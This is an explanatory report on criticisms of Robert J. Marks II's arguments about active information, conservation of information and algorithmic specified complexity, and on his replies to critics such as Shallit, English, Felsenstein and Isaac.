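# Criticisms of Robert J. Marks II's arguments about AI and information, and his replies

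## What Marks claims, and the ideas needed to judge it

Robert J. Marks II (born 1950) is an American electrical and computer engineer and a Distinguished Professor at Baylor University, a Baptist university. His engineering work is in signal processing and neural networks. For about twenty years he has also argued that computer searches cannot create information, that one can measure in bits how meaningful an object is, and that human minds do things no computer ever will. To follow the objections, readers need a little mathematics, namely two ways of measuring information, a theorem about search, and a proof that there are questions no program can decide.

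### Career and institutions

Marks taught at the University of Washington from 1977 to 2003, then moved to Baylor. In 1991 he and his Seattle colleagues used a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units, to forecast demand for electricity. Signal engineers know him for the Zhao–Atlas–Marks distribution, a way of displaying how the frequencies in a signal change over time. He edited the *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks* from 1992 to 1997 and was founding president of the Neural Networks Council of the IEEE, the main professional body for electrical engineers. He still publishes engineering research. In a letter offering lectures to another IEEE society, Marks (2026) lists recent papers on radar and microwave circuits alongside his talks on the limits of AI.

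The disputed work began in 2006, when Marks hired William Dembski as a part-time postdoctoral researcher, funded by a $30,000 gift from a foundation. Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, was already a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause best explains some features of living things. Mainstream biology rejects this view. Baylor's administration learned of the post by December, ended it and returned the unspent money. Marks later described their joint research on a website for an "Evolutionary Informatics Lab". Its stated mission was "investigating how information makes evolution possible", The Daily Orange reported in *Baylor forces professor to shut down site*.

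Baylor took the site off its server in August 2007, a few weeks after Marks discussed the research on a podcast of the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank that supports intelligent design. St. Amant (2007) reported both sides in the student newspaper, in *New intelligent design conflict hits BU*. A Baylor vice president said that Marks had not followed the procedures for posting research and that the subject of the research didn't matter. Marks's lawyer replied that the university had taken no action against other faculty pages that lacked disclaimers and had singled this one out for its content. The site moved to an outside server. The dispute was about procedure and academic freedom, so its outcome has no bearing on whether the lab's theorems were right.

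Winston Ewert, a programmer, became the third regular collaborator, and in 2017 the three men published a textbook, *Introduction to Evolutionary Informatics*. According to a sympathetic summary from Biola University, *Do Computer Simulations Provide Evidence for Evolution*, one of the book's two main aims was to demonstrate that simulations of Darwinian evolution fail to show how unguided processes could generate fitness and information.

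Since 2018 Marks has also directed the Discovery Institute's Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence. The announcement of its founding, Mind Matters' *The Threat, Promise, and Limits of AI* (2018), opened with the question of whether people are unique creatures or "meat-clad robots". The center treats the answer as settled, since its mission, according to the Bradley Center's *About the Center*, is to study AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". The institute's press published Marks's popular book, *Non-Computable You*, in 2022. Readers may reasonably keep the sponsor's commitments in mind, but these don't determine whether any particular argument fails.

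### The three claims, and what joins them

A search program can find something rare, such as a good antenna design among billions of bad ones, sooner than blind guessing would. Marks and Dembski hold that such a program must have started with information about its target, and that finding a better search requires at least as much information as the better search supplies. They call this conservation of information. They measure the information in units of active information, the base-2 logarithm of q/p, where q is the assisted search's probability of success and p is that of blind search.

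In the second claim, Marks and his co-authors propose measuring the meaningful information in an object by its algorithmic specified complexity (ASC), which is its Shannon information minus the length of its shortest description given a context. By this measure, some pictures hold more meaningful information than others, and the difference can be expressed in bits.

Marks also argues, in his summary for the IEEE, that AI "will never possess emotions, creativity, or understanding" because these are non-computable. By this he means that no step-by-step procedure a computer could run will achieve them, however fast the computer. This view conflicts with computationalism, which holds that thinking is a kind of computation and that a suitable computer could therefore think. Marks credits the physicist Roger Penrose, who made a similar case in *The Emperor's New Mind*, as a major influence.

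All three share a view of programs. Marks wrote in *Non-Computable You* (2022) that "computers only do what they're programmed by humans to do," so in his view anything that looks new in a program's output must come from a person. The makers of a successful search supplied the information, and any creativity its result seems to show is also theirs. ASC is meant to measure the kind of content that he thinks designers supply.

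Marks applies this to his own research. The Office of Naval Research paid him and Ben Thompson of Penn State to evolve rules for simulated swarms. In one run, predators called bullies chased prey called dweebs around a square room, while the program searched for rules that would keep the last dweeb alive as long as possible. It found a strategy nobody had written into the code, in which a single dweeb led all the bullies in circles while the others huddled in a corner. When that dweeb died, another took its place. Marks calls the result "a complete surprise" but gives the program no credit for it, because he and Thompson had chosen the range of strategies it searched.

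Much depends on what "put in" means. A program's output follows from its code, its data and any random numbers it draws, so in a nearly trivial sense nothing comes out that wasn't put in. A much stronger sense is that the program's makers already knew what would come out. But neither man knew of the sacrificial dweeb until the search found it, and a program that learns from data or its surroundings can take in a great deal that its makers never knew. The two senses are easy to confuse, and critics often raise this point.

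### Two measures of information

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, tied information to surprise, so less probable outcomes carry more of it. The Shannon information of an outcome with probability P is −log₂ P bits. Heads on a fair coin has probability 1/2 and so carries one bit. If you flip the coin 1,000 times and write 0 for heads and 1 for tails, any particular sequence has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and carries 1,000 bits.

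If the coin is fair, a sequence of 1,000 zeros is exactly as improbable as any other sequence of 1,000 flips, so it also carries 1,000 bits of Shannon information. Most people find this hard to accept, because 1,000 zeros in a row would make anyone suspect the coin. The suspicion is sound because there is an obvious rival explanation, that both sides of the coin are heads. Under that explanation, the sequence has probability 1 and carries 0 bits. The amount of Shannon information therefore always depends on an assumption about how the outcome came about.

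The zeros are also easy to describe, which Kolmogorov complexity measures. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. For the 1,000 zeros, fifteen characters of Python are enough, or about 120 bits. A typical sequence of 1,000 coin flips has no pattern to exploit, so the program has to contain the whole sequence and is close to 1,000 bits long. Marks prefers the name KCS complexity, to share the credit among Andrey Kolmogorov, Gregory Chaitin and Ray Solomonoff, who arrived at the idea independently.

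Counting programs shows that a typical sequence of 1,000 bits can't be described much more briefly. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such sequences but fewer than 2⁹⁸⁰ programs shorter than 980 bits, and each program outputs at most one sequence. So fewer than one sequence in a million (1 in 2²⁰) has a description that saves more than 20 bits. The sequence of zeros is one of these rare exceptions. Intelligent design arguments start from the idea that an outcome seems to call for further explanation when it is improbable under chance yet has a short description.

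The measure depends on the programming language, but only up to a fixed amount, because a translator can convert programs from one language to another. Marks notes that if the shortest Python program for an object is a billion bits long and the translator takes a hundred million, the shortest Basic program is at most about 1.1 billion bits. For an object of 1,000 bits, the translator could be far longer than the program itself, so the comparison above only works if we choose a language first.

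The other is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order, stop at the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits, and print it. That program might be ten thousand bits long, yet it would output a string that, by definition, no program under a million bits can output. Marks gives a version of this argument and credits it to Chaitin. Compression software, which makes files smaller by removing redundancy, therefore gives only an upper bound on complexity. A string can also look random and still have a short description. The numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, written side by side in binary, pass many tests for randomness, but one short sentence describes them.

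### No free lunch

Much of the argument over search is based on the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no search method beats another when results are averaged over all possible problems. *The Law of Conservation of Information*, an article in Salvo, a magazine friendly to intelligent design, credits the idea to Thomas English in 1996 and to David Wolpert and William Macready in 1997.

An example with three closed boxes shows why it holds. Each box contains a 0 or a 1, so there are eight ways to fill them, and you are looking for a 1. Whichever box you open first, it has a 1 in four of the eight fillings. In two of the remaining four, the second box you open has a 1, whichever you pick. The third box has a 1 in one more filling, and in the eighth no box has a 1. Every method that never reopens a box has this same record. A clever rule for choosing the next box doesn't help, because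 across all eight fillings the contents of an open box are no clue to the contents of a closed one.

Salvo illustrates the theorem with a treasure island, where you have to dig up the whole island if you have no map. The comparison is fair if the treasure is equally likely to be anywhere. But the theorem's average gives every conceivable problem the same weight, and by the counting argument above, nearly all of them are as patternless as coin flips. The theorem allows a method that keeps making small improvements to do much better than blind search when good solutions tend to lie near other good ones. Marks and Dembski reply by asking how much information it takes to have the right method for the right problem. Conservation of information is their attempt to measure that, and it goes beyond the no-free-lunch theorem.

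### What no program can decide

An algorithm is a set of step-by-step instructions for a task. Marks's first example is a recipe for German chocolate cake. In 1936 Alan Turing made the idea precise with an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a table of rules. Given enough time and tape, this machine can carry out any algorithm that a modern supercomputer can, so today's AI can't compute anything that Turing's machine can't.

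Turing found such a limit in the halting problem, which is to determine in advance whether a program will finish or loop forever. Running the program isn't a sure test, because one that has run for a year might stop five seconds later. Turing proved that no single program can inspect any other and give the right answer every time.

Suppose a program H could determine whether any program halts on any input. Given the text of a program p and an input i, H outputs 1 if p eventually halts on i and 0 if p runs forever. Now write a second program, N, that takes the text of any program p and uses H to check whether p halts when given its own text as input. If H outputs 1, N loops forever. If H outputs 0, N halts. Then run N on its own text. If H outputs 1, meaning that N halts, N loops forever. If H outputs 0, meaning that N runs forever, N halts. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program exists.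 Marks gives essentially this proof in an endnote, and it is correct.

The halting theorem rules out a single program that correctly decides, in every case, whether a program will halt, but programs can still settle particular cases. Marks lists several conjectures that a program able to decide every case would resolve, because for each conjecture a program can be written to search for a counterexample and stop if it finds one.

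The theorem is also about programs, so applying it to minds requires a further argument that people do something no algorithm does. *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft of the "yes" side of a proposed debate book, accepts the halting problem as a proof of non-computability but says that no argument of that kind about cognition has been generally accepted. Selmer Bringsjord was to write the "no" side. He devised the Lovelace test, which Marks uses to judge machine creativity. A program passes the test if its makers cannot explain how it produced its output.

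### The critics

Five critics appear repeatedly in this report. Jeffrey Shallit, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, challenged Marks to say which of two pictures holds more information. Tom English, who also did early work on no free lunch, disputes what the conservation theorems measure. Joe Felsenstein, a population geneticist at the University of Washington, asks whether those theorems apply to evolving organisms. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, objects to treating all possibilities as equally likely. Randy Isaac, a physicist who used to head the American Scientific Affiliation, an association of Christians in science, criticized the 2017 textbook.

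Some of Marks's critics had argued with Dembski before Marks became involved, and those older criticisms do not automatically apply to Marks. For example, Shallit (2002) dismissed *No Free Lunch* as "a poorly written piece of propaganda", but Dembski wrote that book alone. Similarly, Ewert, the computer engineer Eric Holloway and the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor have answered critics under their own names, and those arguments are theirs, though Marks may agree with them.

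Much of the exchange took place on blogs and podcasts, where papers and rebuttals could appear within weeks and sometimes changed or disappeared later. In an early example, Marks and Dembski posted an essay on the lab's website about a simulation of evolution called "ev". They claimed that blind search would solve ev's problem better than the evolutionary method did. A blog post, *Unacknowledged Errors in “Unacknowledged Costs” Essay*, criticized them for this claim. Marks does sometimes concede errors. After the 2017 textbook came out, a reader wrote his own simulation of a peg-jumping puzzle from the book and told Marks that the published odds of winning were wrong. "And he was right," Marks writes, adding that the error was embarrassing but too small to alter the book's conclusions. Ewert then worked out the exact odds.

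## The dispute over conservation of information

Suppose a lock has 1,024 possible codes and you get one try. A blind guess succeeds with probability p = 1/1,024. If someone gives you a true hint that leaves only 16 codes, your chance rises to q = 1/16. The hint's active information is log₂(q/p) = log₂ 64, or 6 bits. In *Conservation of Information in Search*, Dembski and Marks (2009) call the difficulty of the whole problem, here 10 bits, endogenous information. They call the difficulty that remains after the hint, here the 4 bits needed to pick the right code out of 16, exogenous information. A false hint sends you to the wrong codes, which lowers q below p and makes active information negative.

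Nobody disputes this arithmetic. Erik Tellgren, who reviewed a draft of the paper, observed in *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"* that all three quantities are logarithms of probabilities, labeled as information. The label matters because Dembski and Marks use "active information" to mean both the number and the knowledge about the problem that someone built into the search. Much of the dispute is about whether the number measures that knowledge.

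### The search for a search

Dembski and Marks argue that good hints are rare among possible hints, so finding one is itself a search. Dembski had worked out a version of this argument alone by May 2006, in a draft called *The Conservation of Information*, some months before Marks hired him.

The basic result follows from Markov's inequality. Imagine a large pool of search methods, each with some chance of opening the lock, and draw one at random. Suppose the average chance is p = 1/1,024, no better than blind guessing. Let f be the fraction of methods whose chance is at least q = 1/16. Those methods contribute at least f × q to the average, and the others can't contribute less than zero, so f × q is at most p, and f is at most p/q = 1/64. The probability of drawing such a method is therefore at most 1/64, which amounts to at least 6 bits, as much as a 1/16 chance saves over blind guessing.

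A simple pool of hints shows the same thing. If the 1,024 codes are divided into 64 groups of 16, and each group has a hint saying that the correct code is in it, only one hint is true. Someone who picks a hint at random and then guesses a code from its group has a 1/64 × 1/16 = 1/1,024 chance of being right, the same as guessing without a hint.

In *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and Marks (2010) prove a much stronger result for a pool containing every possible way of spreading probability over the codes, all weighted equally. For a single target among K possibilities, the fraction of the pool that gives the target a probability of at least q is (1 − q)^(K−1). For our lock, this is (15/16)^1,023, or about 2⁻⁹⁵. Changing only the pool therefore raises the information needed to find a good enough method from 6 bits to 95.

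So a lot depends on where the pool comes from. Suppose half the hints in circulation are true, perhaps because the people who give them have usually seen the lock opened. The average chance of success is then at least 1/32, and the same inequality guarantees only that finding a true hint takes at least 1 bit of information. Dembski and Marks reply that a pool that good already contains active information, and that one can ask how it arose. That question can be repeated forever, but the theorem guarantees that a lot of information is needed at each stage only if each pool is drawn from a larger one whose average is no better than blind search, and whether that happens in nature isn't a mathematical question.

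### The uniform baseline

Häggström and Tellgren both object to treating a uniform distribution, in which every possibility is equally likely, as a fact about nature. Häggström's preprint *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2005) criticized only Dembski and predates the joint papers, but the objection still applies to them wherever they rely on the same assumption.

This is a slightly unfair description of what Dembski and Marks wrote. They say that people assume a uniform distribution when they have no information about the problem, and they cite Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, an eighteenth-century rule for assigning probabilities in ignorance. They also say that "other baselines can be used." But ignorance is a fact about the person guessing. If you know nothing about a lock, you may as well treat all codes as equally likely, even though the owner may have used a birthday.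 To conclude that nature was unlikely to produce a good search, you need evidence about how nature produces searches.

In his popular account *Conservation of Information Made Simple* (Evolution News & Views, 2012), Dembski estimates that no more than 1 in 10⁶⁰ chains of 100 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, will fold in a way that might make a working protein. He notes that this assumes a uniform distribution, in which every chain is equally likely. The figure may be a fair estimate of how rare such proteins are, but it would be the probability of evolving one only if evolution assembled each protein by picking amino acids at random, with each equally likely.

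Critics had objected to Dembski's probabilities before. In the early 2000s he argued for a law under which natural selection cannot put "complex specified information" into a genome, as Felsenstein summarizes it in *Is there a more fundamental theorem of natural selection?*. This is roughly a pattern that is both improbable and independently describable. The biologist Wesley Elsberry and Shallit objected that Dembski sometimes calculated improbability from a uniform distribution and sometimes from an object's known history, which let him find design or reject it almost as he liked. They also faulted his proof that deterministic processes can't generate such information. These criticisms don't refute the search-for-a-search theorem, which uses neither specified patterns nor that proof, but the complaint about the choice of probabilities still applies, for the reasons Häggström and Tellgren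 give.

### Blind guesses that score as knowledge

English objects that the measure counts extra guesses as information. If you have no hint and try 16 different codes, your chance of opening the lock is 16/1,024, sixteen times that of a single guess. You therefore score 4 bits of active information while knowing no more about the code than before. English's *Work is not information* (2009) uses the example of guessing a DNA sequence of 300 bases by rolling a four-sided die. Repeating the whole procedure 1,000 times makes a hit more likely, but the extra rolls only add work and provide no information about the sequence.

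He is right about the text. Dembski and Marks define active information as problem-specific information, but in a passage on repeated blind queries they write that "active information is therefore introduced from repeated queries." They calculate that two queries supply 1 bit and that 1,024 supply just 1 bit more than 512.

Dembski and Marks avoid this mistake elsewhere. In their example of a lock with five wheels of ten digits each, they allow eight tries both with and without the hint, so all 5 bits gained come from learning that every digit is even. In the 2010 paper they treat a series of tries as one draw from a larger space, so 16 blind guesses score zero when measured against 16 blind guesses. English's objection therefore doesn't refute the theorem. Nor does an error he found in a conference paper, where they called the set of all search algorithms finite. The set is infinite because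 a method that makes random choices can use any of infinitely many probabilities, but the 2010 proof allows for an infinite set.

Giving both sides the same number of tries is harder in biology. English asked Ewert how anyone could measure active information in evolution, which does not stop and return a result. Ewert answered on Uncommon Descent, an intelligent design blog, that one could treat whole populations or histories of life as the items being searched. Or one could model evolution as a search that stops at its target, then subtract what the stopping contributes, which he put at no more than the logarithm of the number of queries.

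English pointed out in *Responding to Dr. Ewert* (2015) that this limit came from the 2009 paper and that the group had since changed its definition of a search. Under the new definition, he wrote, the number of tries isn't part of the calculation. His example was getting a royal flush in poker. A blind dealer who stops at the first royal flush needs about 450,000 hands for an even chance of getting one, while a cheat might have an even chance on a single deal. Both score about 18 bits. Ewert had used birds as his target, but English said that nobody knows the probabilities the calculation requires for them or could justify a particular baseline.

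### Weasel and the shape of fitness

Felsenstein asks what follows from the theorems, without disputing them. He starts with Weasel, a small program that Richard Dawkins described in *The Blind Watchmaker*. It begins with 28 random characters, makes copies with random changes, keeps the copy closest to "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL" and repeats. With 27 possible characters in each position, there are about 10⁴⁰ possible strings. In *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else*, Felsenstein compares the roughly 10⁴⁰ tries that blind search needs with about 728 for one version of the program. The logarithm of the ratio is about 124 bits.

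Dembski and Marks would say that the 124 bits were in the program from the start, which is a reasonable description of Weasel because Dawkins typed in the target phrase. A commenter on the blog post *Dembski and Marks Get One Past the Reviewers* (2009) complained that they had analyzed a different program, a "partitioned search", which never changes a letter once it is right. The complaint is correct, but both programs compare their strings with a phrase that somebody supplied.

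Organisms have fitness, roughly how well they survive and reproduce, instead of a target phrase. Biologists picture fitness as a landscape in which each genotype (an organism's genetic makeup) is a location and its fitness is the height there. Felsenstein reads Dembski and Marks as saying that the information is in the shape of this landscape and that natural selection transfers it into the genome. But in that case natural selection works, and a designer who had shaped the landscape could leave the rest to selection. Felsenstein says this would support theistic evolution, not intelligent design.

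Felsenstein also doubts that the fitness landscape needs a designer. Selection requires a smooth landscape, in which small genetic changes usually make small differences to fitness. Ordinary physics tends to produce this smoothness because most things interact weakly at a distance. For example, moving a pebble in his back yard doesn't rearrange the trees and fences.

He and English developed the argument in March 2015, in reply to a paper by Dembski, Ewert and Marks. Ewert responded that they hadn't disputed any of the theorems. He argued that a process biased toward producing birds is at least as improbable as birds are, so evolution only moves the improbability from the bird to the process. He added that explaining a useful fitness landscape requires something beyond Darwinism, "such as laws or self-organization".

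Felsenstein answered in November, in *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* on The Panda's Thumb, that the laws could be those of physics and the self-organization could be reproduction. He accepted the theorems, but said that their pool of searches included methods that ignore fitness and methods that prefer lower fitness. Ewert's own description supports Felsenstein on this. In a comment quoted in a critic's blog post, *Dembski's, Ewert's and Marks's Concept of a Search Applied to Exhaustive Searches* (2013), Ewert says that picking a search at random means picking each of its six components at random, including the one that decides where to look next. Organisms whose fitness affects how well they reproduce are already far from such a random draw. In Felsenstein and English's simple model, they do better than random guessing even on extremely rough landscapes.

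Marks draws the conclusion about design himself. In the same post, on his lab's website, he wrote that the regress of information sources "points to the need for an ultimate information source qua intelligent designer." That conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem without the further premise that the regress could not stop at physics and reproduction.

Ewert's later reply that year narrowed the disagreement. He agreed that weak long-range interactions would make the landscape somewhat smoother than chance and so supply some active information. He didn't think they would supply enough for biology, but wrote, "I do not have a proof of this." He said Felsenstein hadn't shown that they would be enough either, and that the smoothness in existing computer models came from their designers' purposes. Showing that physical smoothness alone was enough would evidently refute Ewert's position. The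 Panda's Thumb's *Game over for antievolutionary No Free Lunch argument* (2015) treated his concession as total defeat, which overstates it, because he conceded that there was a source of information but not that it was enough. After this exchange, though, the theorem could no longer support the argument without evidence from biologists about how smooth real fitness landscapes are.

Felsenstein turned to that evidence ten years later, after Dembski published two new posts in January 2025. Dembski had asked how many of the ways a mountain could form would leave a gradual path to the top. In *Conservation of arguments*, on The Panda's Thumb, Felsenstein replied that gradual paths are rare only if all fitness landscapes are equally probable. If they were, nearby genotypes would have unrelated fitnesses. Changing one base in a person's DNA would then affect fitness as much as replacing the whole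 genome with a random sequence, which would alter about 2.25 billion bases, and real mutations don't behave that way. All genes would also interact strongly, whereas changes in the genes for earwax generally have little effect on the kidneys.

This is strong evidence against a completely random landscape. It doesn't measure how much active information birds required, but given English's point about the missing probabilities, it isn't clear that anyone could. Felsenstein admits that his other argument, that landscapes must be smooth because we evolved, won't persuade anyone who doubts that selection played a large part in our evolution.

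### Marks answers Schneider

Marks conceded an important point in the dispute over ev, a program written by Thomas Schneider, a biologist at the US National Cancer Institute. Ev simulates the evolution of binding sites, the places on a genome where a protein attaches. Each simulated organism has 256 bases and 16 sites. In every generation, the program counts each organism's mistakes, replaces the worse half of the population with copies of the better half, and mutates every organism at one random point. The sites start with no measurable information and reach about 4 bits each, the amount needed to pick out 16 places among 256. Schneider (2001) reported that this took 704 generations and 22,528 simulated deaths.

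Dembski, then writing alone, accused Schneider of smuggling the information in by programming the count of mistakes and adding a special rule for ties. Schneider replied that mistakes affect survival in nature too, since a bacterium that can't digest the only available sugar will starve. He then removed the rule for ties, and the sites still gained information.

In their own analysis, published in 2010, Marks, Dembski, Ewert and George Montañez concluded that ev exploits existing sources of information and gives little evidence that a Darwinian search can generate more. Schneider objected that they had overlooked the information in the binding sites, which starts at zero and rises. In September 2011 Marks replied that he agreed with Schneider that the genome gains information by extracting it from the environment. Schneider answered that this is what happens in nature, and that the dispute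 was therefore over.

The dispute was more or less settled on the narrow question of whether selection can put information into a genome. Marks continued to argue about efficiency. In *Meeting Chaitin's Challenge* (2017), he says his group used the knowledge built into Schneider's ev program to get the same kind of results much faster with simple hill climbing, which tries random changes and keeps the improvements. But Schneider had himself called evolution a "rather inefficient" way to gain information, so they hardly disagree on this.

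### Marks answers Isaac

In *Meeting Chaitin's Challenge*, Marks responded to Isaac's review of the 2017 textbook. Isaac had advised readers who wanted insight into biological evolution to look elsewhere. Marks agreed, because the book is about models of evolution. The title refers to Chaitin's call for mathematicians to prove Darwin right or wrong. Marks answers that no model of Darwinian evolution works, or ever will, without a guiding source of knowledge, which he calls an oracle.

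Isaac objected that the goals in such models don't come from any study of nature. Marks replied that this would disqualify ev, Avida (in which small self-copying programs earn rewards for performing logical operations), and every other evolution model he knew of, leaving no mathematical model of Darwinian evolution. He added that if evolution does have a goal, as he thinks some biologists' work suggests, the models apply and so do his criticisms.

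Felsenstein and English's model has no target, only organisms whose genotypes differ in fitness, so it is hard to fit into this dilemma. Marks could answer that it produces nothing very complex. He invites anyone with an unguided model that ends in "significant specified complexity" to let him know. Whether anyone could meet this challenge depends on what he means by guidance. If he means active information, every model that beats blind search is guided by definition, so the lack of a counterexample is no evidence about design. If he means a goal that a programmer chose, the challenge is fair, but past failures to meet it can't support the claim "nor will there ever be".

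Isaac made what seems to be the decisive point about nature in *Rejoinder*, arguing that simulations need input from an intelligent source because people make them, but this doesn't mean the processes they simulate need it too. Storms, for example, form without the programmers that weather forecasts depend on. He also said that Marks calculates his probabilities as if complex molecules formed from scratch, whereas each generation begins with DNA that already works. Isaac's reply leaves open why the world has laws under which evolution can succeed. Felsenstein, too, is content to leave that question to arguments about where the laws of physics come from.

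### From search programs to AI

Isaac's reply does not work for AI, because AI programs have programmers. Dembski and Marks write that the information in a successful search "results from the action of the programmer", who decides how knowledge about the problem gets into the algorithm, and this is sound as engineering advice.

A high score for active information doesn't show that a program's maker knew the answer. One of Dembski and Marks's own examples of information that helps a search is listening to a lock's tumblers. A program with a microphone could do that and open a lock whose code its maker never knew. The program would get the code from the lock, using a method its maker supplied.

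In his reply to Isaac, Marks also claims that programs such as Avida evolve only up to their oracle's level of expertise. But in chess, the oracle can be just a rule for telling who has won. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind presented later in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules, and became far stronger than the people who built it. The rules of chess logically determine the best moves, so a defender of conservation of information can say that AlphaZero created nothing. However, AlphaZero needed millions of games to get from the rules to strong play, and active information doesn't distinguish that work from its programmers' knowledge.

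## Shallit's question about pictures of Mount Rushmore and Mount Fuji

Active information describes searches, but Marks also thinks that finished objects differ in how much information they contain. In August 2014, while promoting a book of conference papers in Human Events' *Biological information*, he admitted that people can't agree on simple questions, such as whether shredding a DVD destroys information. "Yet we all agree", he said, that a picture of Mount Rushmore with its four presidents contains more information than a picture of Mount Fuji, and that a bacterium contains more than a speck of sand. He explained that many of the conference's participants favored intelligent design because in our experience elsewhere "information is only created by intelligent agents."

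Shallit disagreed, and on September 9, 2014 he asked Marks for the calculation behind the comparison. He asked again after three months, after six months and then every year. In *The Robert Marks Evasion*, a post for the seventh anniversary of the first request, Shallit (2021) wrote that Marks had still not responded.

By then Marks had replied, though not to Shallit. The podcast episode *Robert J. Marks on Specified Complexity and Meaningful Information (Part II)* first aired on December 10, 2020, and Mind Matters' *Complexity Is Not Always a Bad Thing* (2020) printed his answer that month. Shallit's readers seem to have noticed it only when the site ran it again in October 2021. In the later transcript, Mind Matters' *Does Mt Rushmore contain no more information than Mt Fuji?*, Egnor tells Marks that Shallit "claims" Mount Rushmore has no more information than Mount Fuji. Marks answers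 that it obviously has more, if one means meaningful information. He says Rushmore has Lincoln, Roosevelt and Washington, while Fuji is "a big chocolate gumdrop." He supposes that Shallit was thinking of Shannon information, since the two pictures might take up equal space on a camera. He says that measuring meaning requires ASC and refers listeners to a chapter of the 2017 textbook, but he gives no number for either picture.

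Shallit correctly responded in the comments under his post that he had made no claim about the mountains, that he had asked for a calculation about pictures, and that Marks had merely repeated that the answer was obvious. In a 2018 comment thread, Shallit had said that a photograph of Rushmore might contain more information than one of Fuji, or less, or the same amount, depending on things like resolution and compression.

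Shallit also complained that "meaningful information" has no rigorous definition. That goes too far, because algorithmic specified complexity (ASC) has a precise formula. It is less clear that the formula gives the answer Marks wants.

### How ASC works

The ASC of an object X is

ASC(X) = −log₂ P(X) − K(X|C).

P is the chance model, a hypothesis about how X arose that assigns a probability to every possible object. If that hypothesis is true, −log₂ P(X) is the Shannon information of X. C is the context, background data such as a dictionary or a collection of portraits, and K(X|C) is the length of the shortest program that outputs X when given C as input. An object scores high if it is improbable under P and easy to describe using C.

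In *Algorithmic Specified Complexity*, Ewert, Dembski and Marks consider a sequence of 1,000 random bits. If P models fair coin flips, any sequence of that length carries 1,000 bits of Shannon information. Describing a random one takes about 1,020 bits, because the description must also give the length, so the score is about −20. A description of 1,000 zeros needs little more than the length, so the score is about 980. These figures leave out the fixed length of the program that reads the description. With the fifteen-character Python program counted in full, the zeros score 880.

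A theorem explains why such scores are interesting. If P is the true account of how X arose, the probability of a score of α bits or more is at most 2^−α, or about one in a million for 20 bits. The proof starts from the fact that a score of at least α means P(X) is at most 2^−α × 2^−K(X|C). The terms 2^−K(X|C) add up to at most 1, provided no program is the beginning of another, which is a standard convention. The probabilities of all the objects that score that high therefore add up to at most 2^−α. The theorem assumes that nobody chose P or C to suit the object after seeing it.

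A high score is thus a reason to reject P. The score depends heavily on P and C, as Ewert and colleagues' own example shows. They score the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", stored in a format that uses 32 bits per character.

| Chance model | Context | ASC (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A coin flip for each bit in the file | The alphabet | 1,161 |
| Random letters and spaces | The alphabet | −11 |
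| Random letters and spaces | 615,100 words from the *Oxford English Dictionary* | 25 |
| Random letters and spaces | Ten words, including all those in the sentence | 168 |

They give the first three scores, and the last follows from their figure of 36 bits for the description. The score of 1,161 comes almost entirely from the file format rather than from the English text. The format uses 32 bits per character when fewer than five would be enough. Stored the same way, 43 random keystrokes would also score 1,161.

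Noise can also score well against the wrong chance model. Ewert and colleagues take 1,000 flips of a biased coin that gives a 1 two-thirds of the time and score them as if the coin were fair. They get 343 bits because they used natural logarithms to calculate the average information per flip and mistakenly labeled the result as bits. The correct score is about 62 bits, which is still ample reason to reject a fair coin, though the sequence means nothing. They correctly conclude that the score tests the random model and "does not exclude the existence of another more accurate model".

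### Lincoln and the bowling ball

On the podcast, Marks introduced ASC through Kolmogorov complexity. A program that tells a 3D printer to make a bowling ball only has to specify a sphere with three holes. A program for a detailed bust of Lincoln also has to specify his lips, beard, eyebrows and mole, so it is much longer, which means the bust has more Kolmogorov complexity. This is true, but ASC subtracts description length, so the added detail lowers the bust's ASC, other things being equal.

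Suppose, for illustration, that each object fills a file of a million bits, and that the shortest description is 1,000 bits long for the ball and 400,000 for the bust. If P treats each bit as a fair coin flip, the ball scores 999,000 and the bust 600,000. If portraits of Lincoln are then added to the context, so that describing the bust takes only 5,000 bits, its score rises to 995,000, which is still less than the ball's. No context could put the bust more than 1,000 bits ahead of the ball, because a million-bit file can't score more than a million bits under coin flips. For the same reason, a blank picture would score higher than almost any photograph of Mount Rushmore, and no photograph could beat it by more than the few bits needed to describe the blank one.

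Marks gets the ranking he wants only if plain shapes are common under the chance model. Suppose the ball has probability 2^−1,000 and the bust 2^−400,000. The ball then scores 0, as does the bust without the portraits. With the portraits, the bust scores 395,000.

This comparison is probably the best case for Marks's answer, because volcanoes often form cones but erosion doesn't carve likenesses of presidents. Most of the data in a photograph records clouds, trees and grain. If P describes such details well, they add about as much to the Shannon information as to the description length, so they cancel out and leave the match between the rock and the presidents' portraits.

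However, someone has to choose this chance model, and Shallit's distinction between mountains and pictures of them affects the choice. Geology may be extremely unlikely to produce carved presidents, but people photograph Mount Rushmore all the time. If P describes the photographs people take, Rushmore loses much of its advantage.

The choice of context is just as open. Ewert, Dembski and Marks published a 2015 paper on measuring meaning in images, which Marks and Ewert discussed in the ID the Future podcast episode *Algorithmic Specified Complexity Part III* (2016). According to the show notes, Mount Rushmore has high ASC in the context of our familiarity with human heads and historical figures. A gelatinous alien who had never seen a humanoid would find no meaning in the faces. But someone who grew up with Hokusai's prints of Mount Fuji also has a context that shortens descriptions of Fuji,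 much as portraits of presidents shorten descriptions of Rushmore.

Ewert and colleagues accept that context is subjective, and illustrate this with Arabic, which looks like scribbling to people who can't read it. They ask only that the context be independent of the object. This is a sensible view of meaning. It also means that whether one picture has "more information" than another depends on the viewer as well as the pictures, so the agreement Marks appealed to in 2014 may show only that he and his readers have similar contexts.

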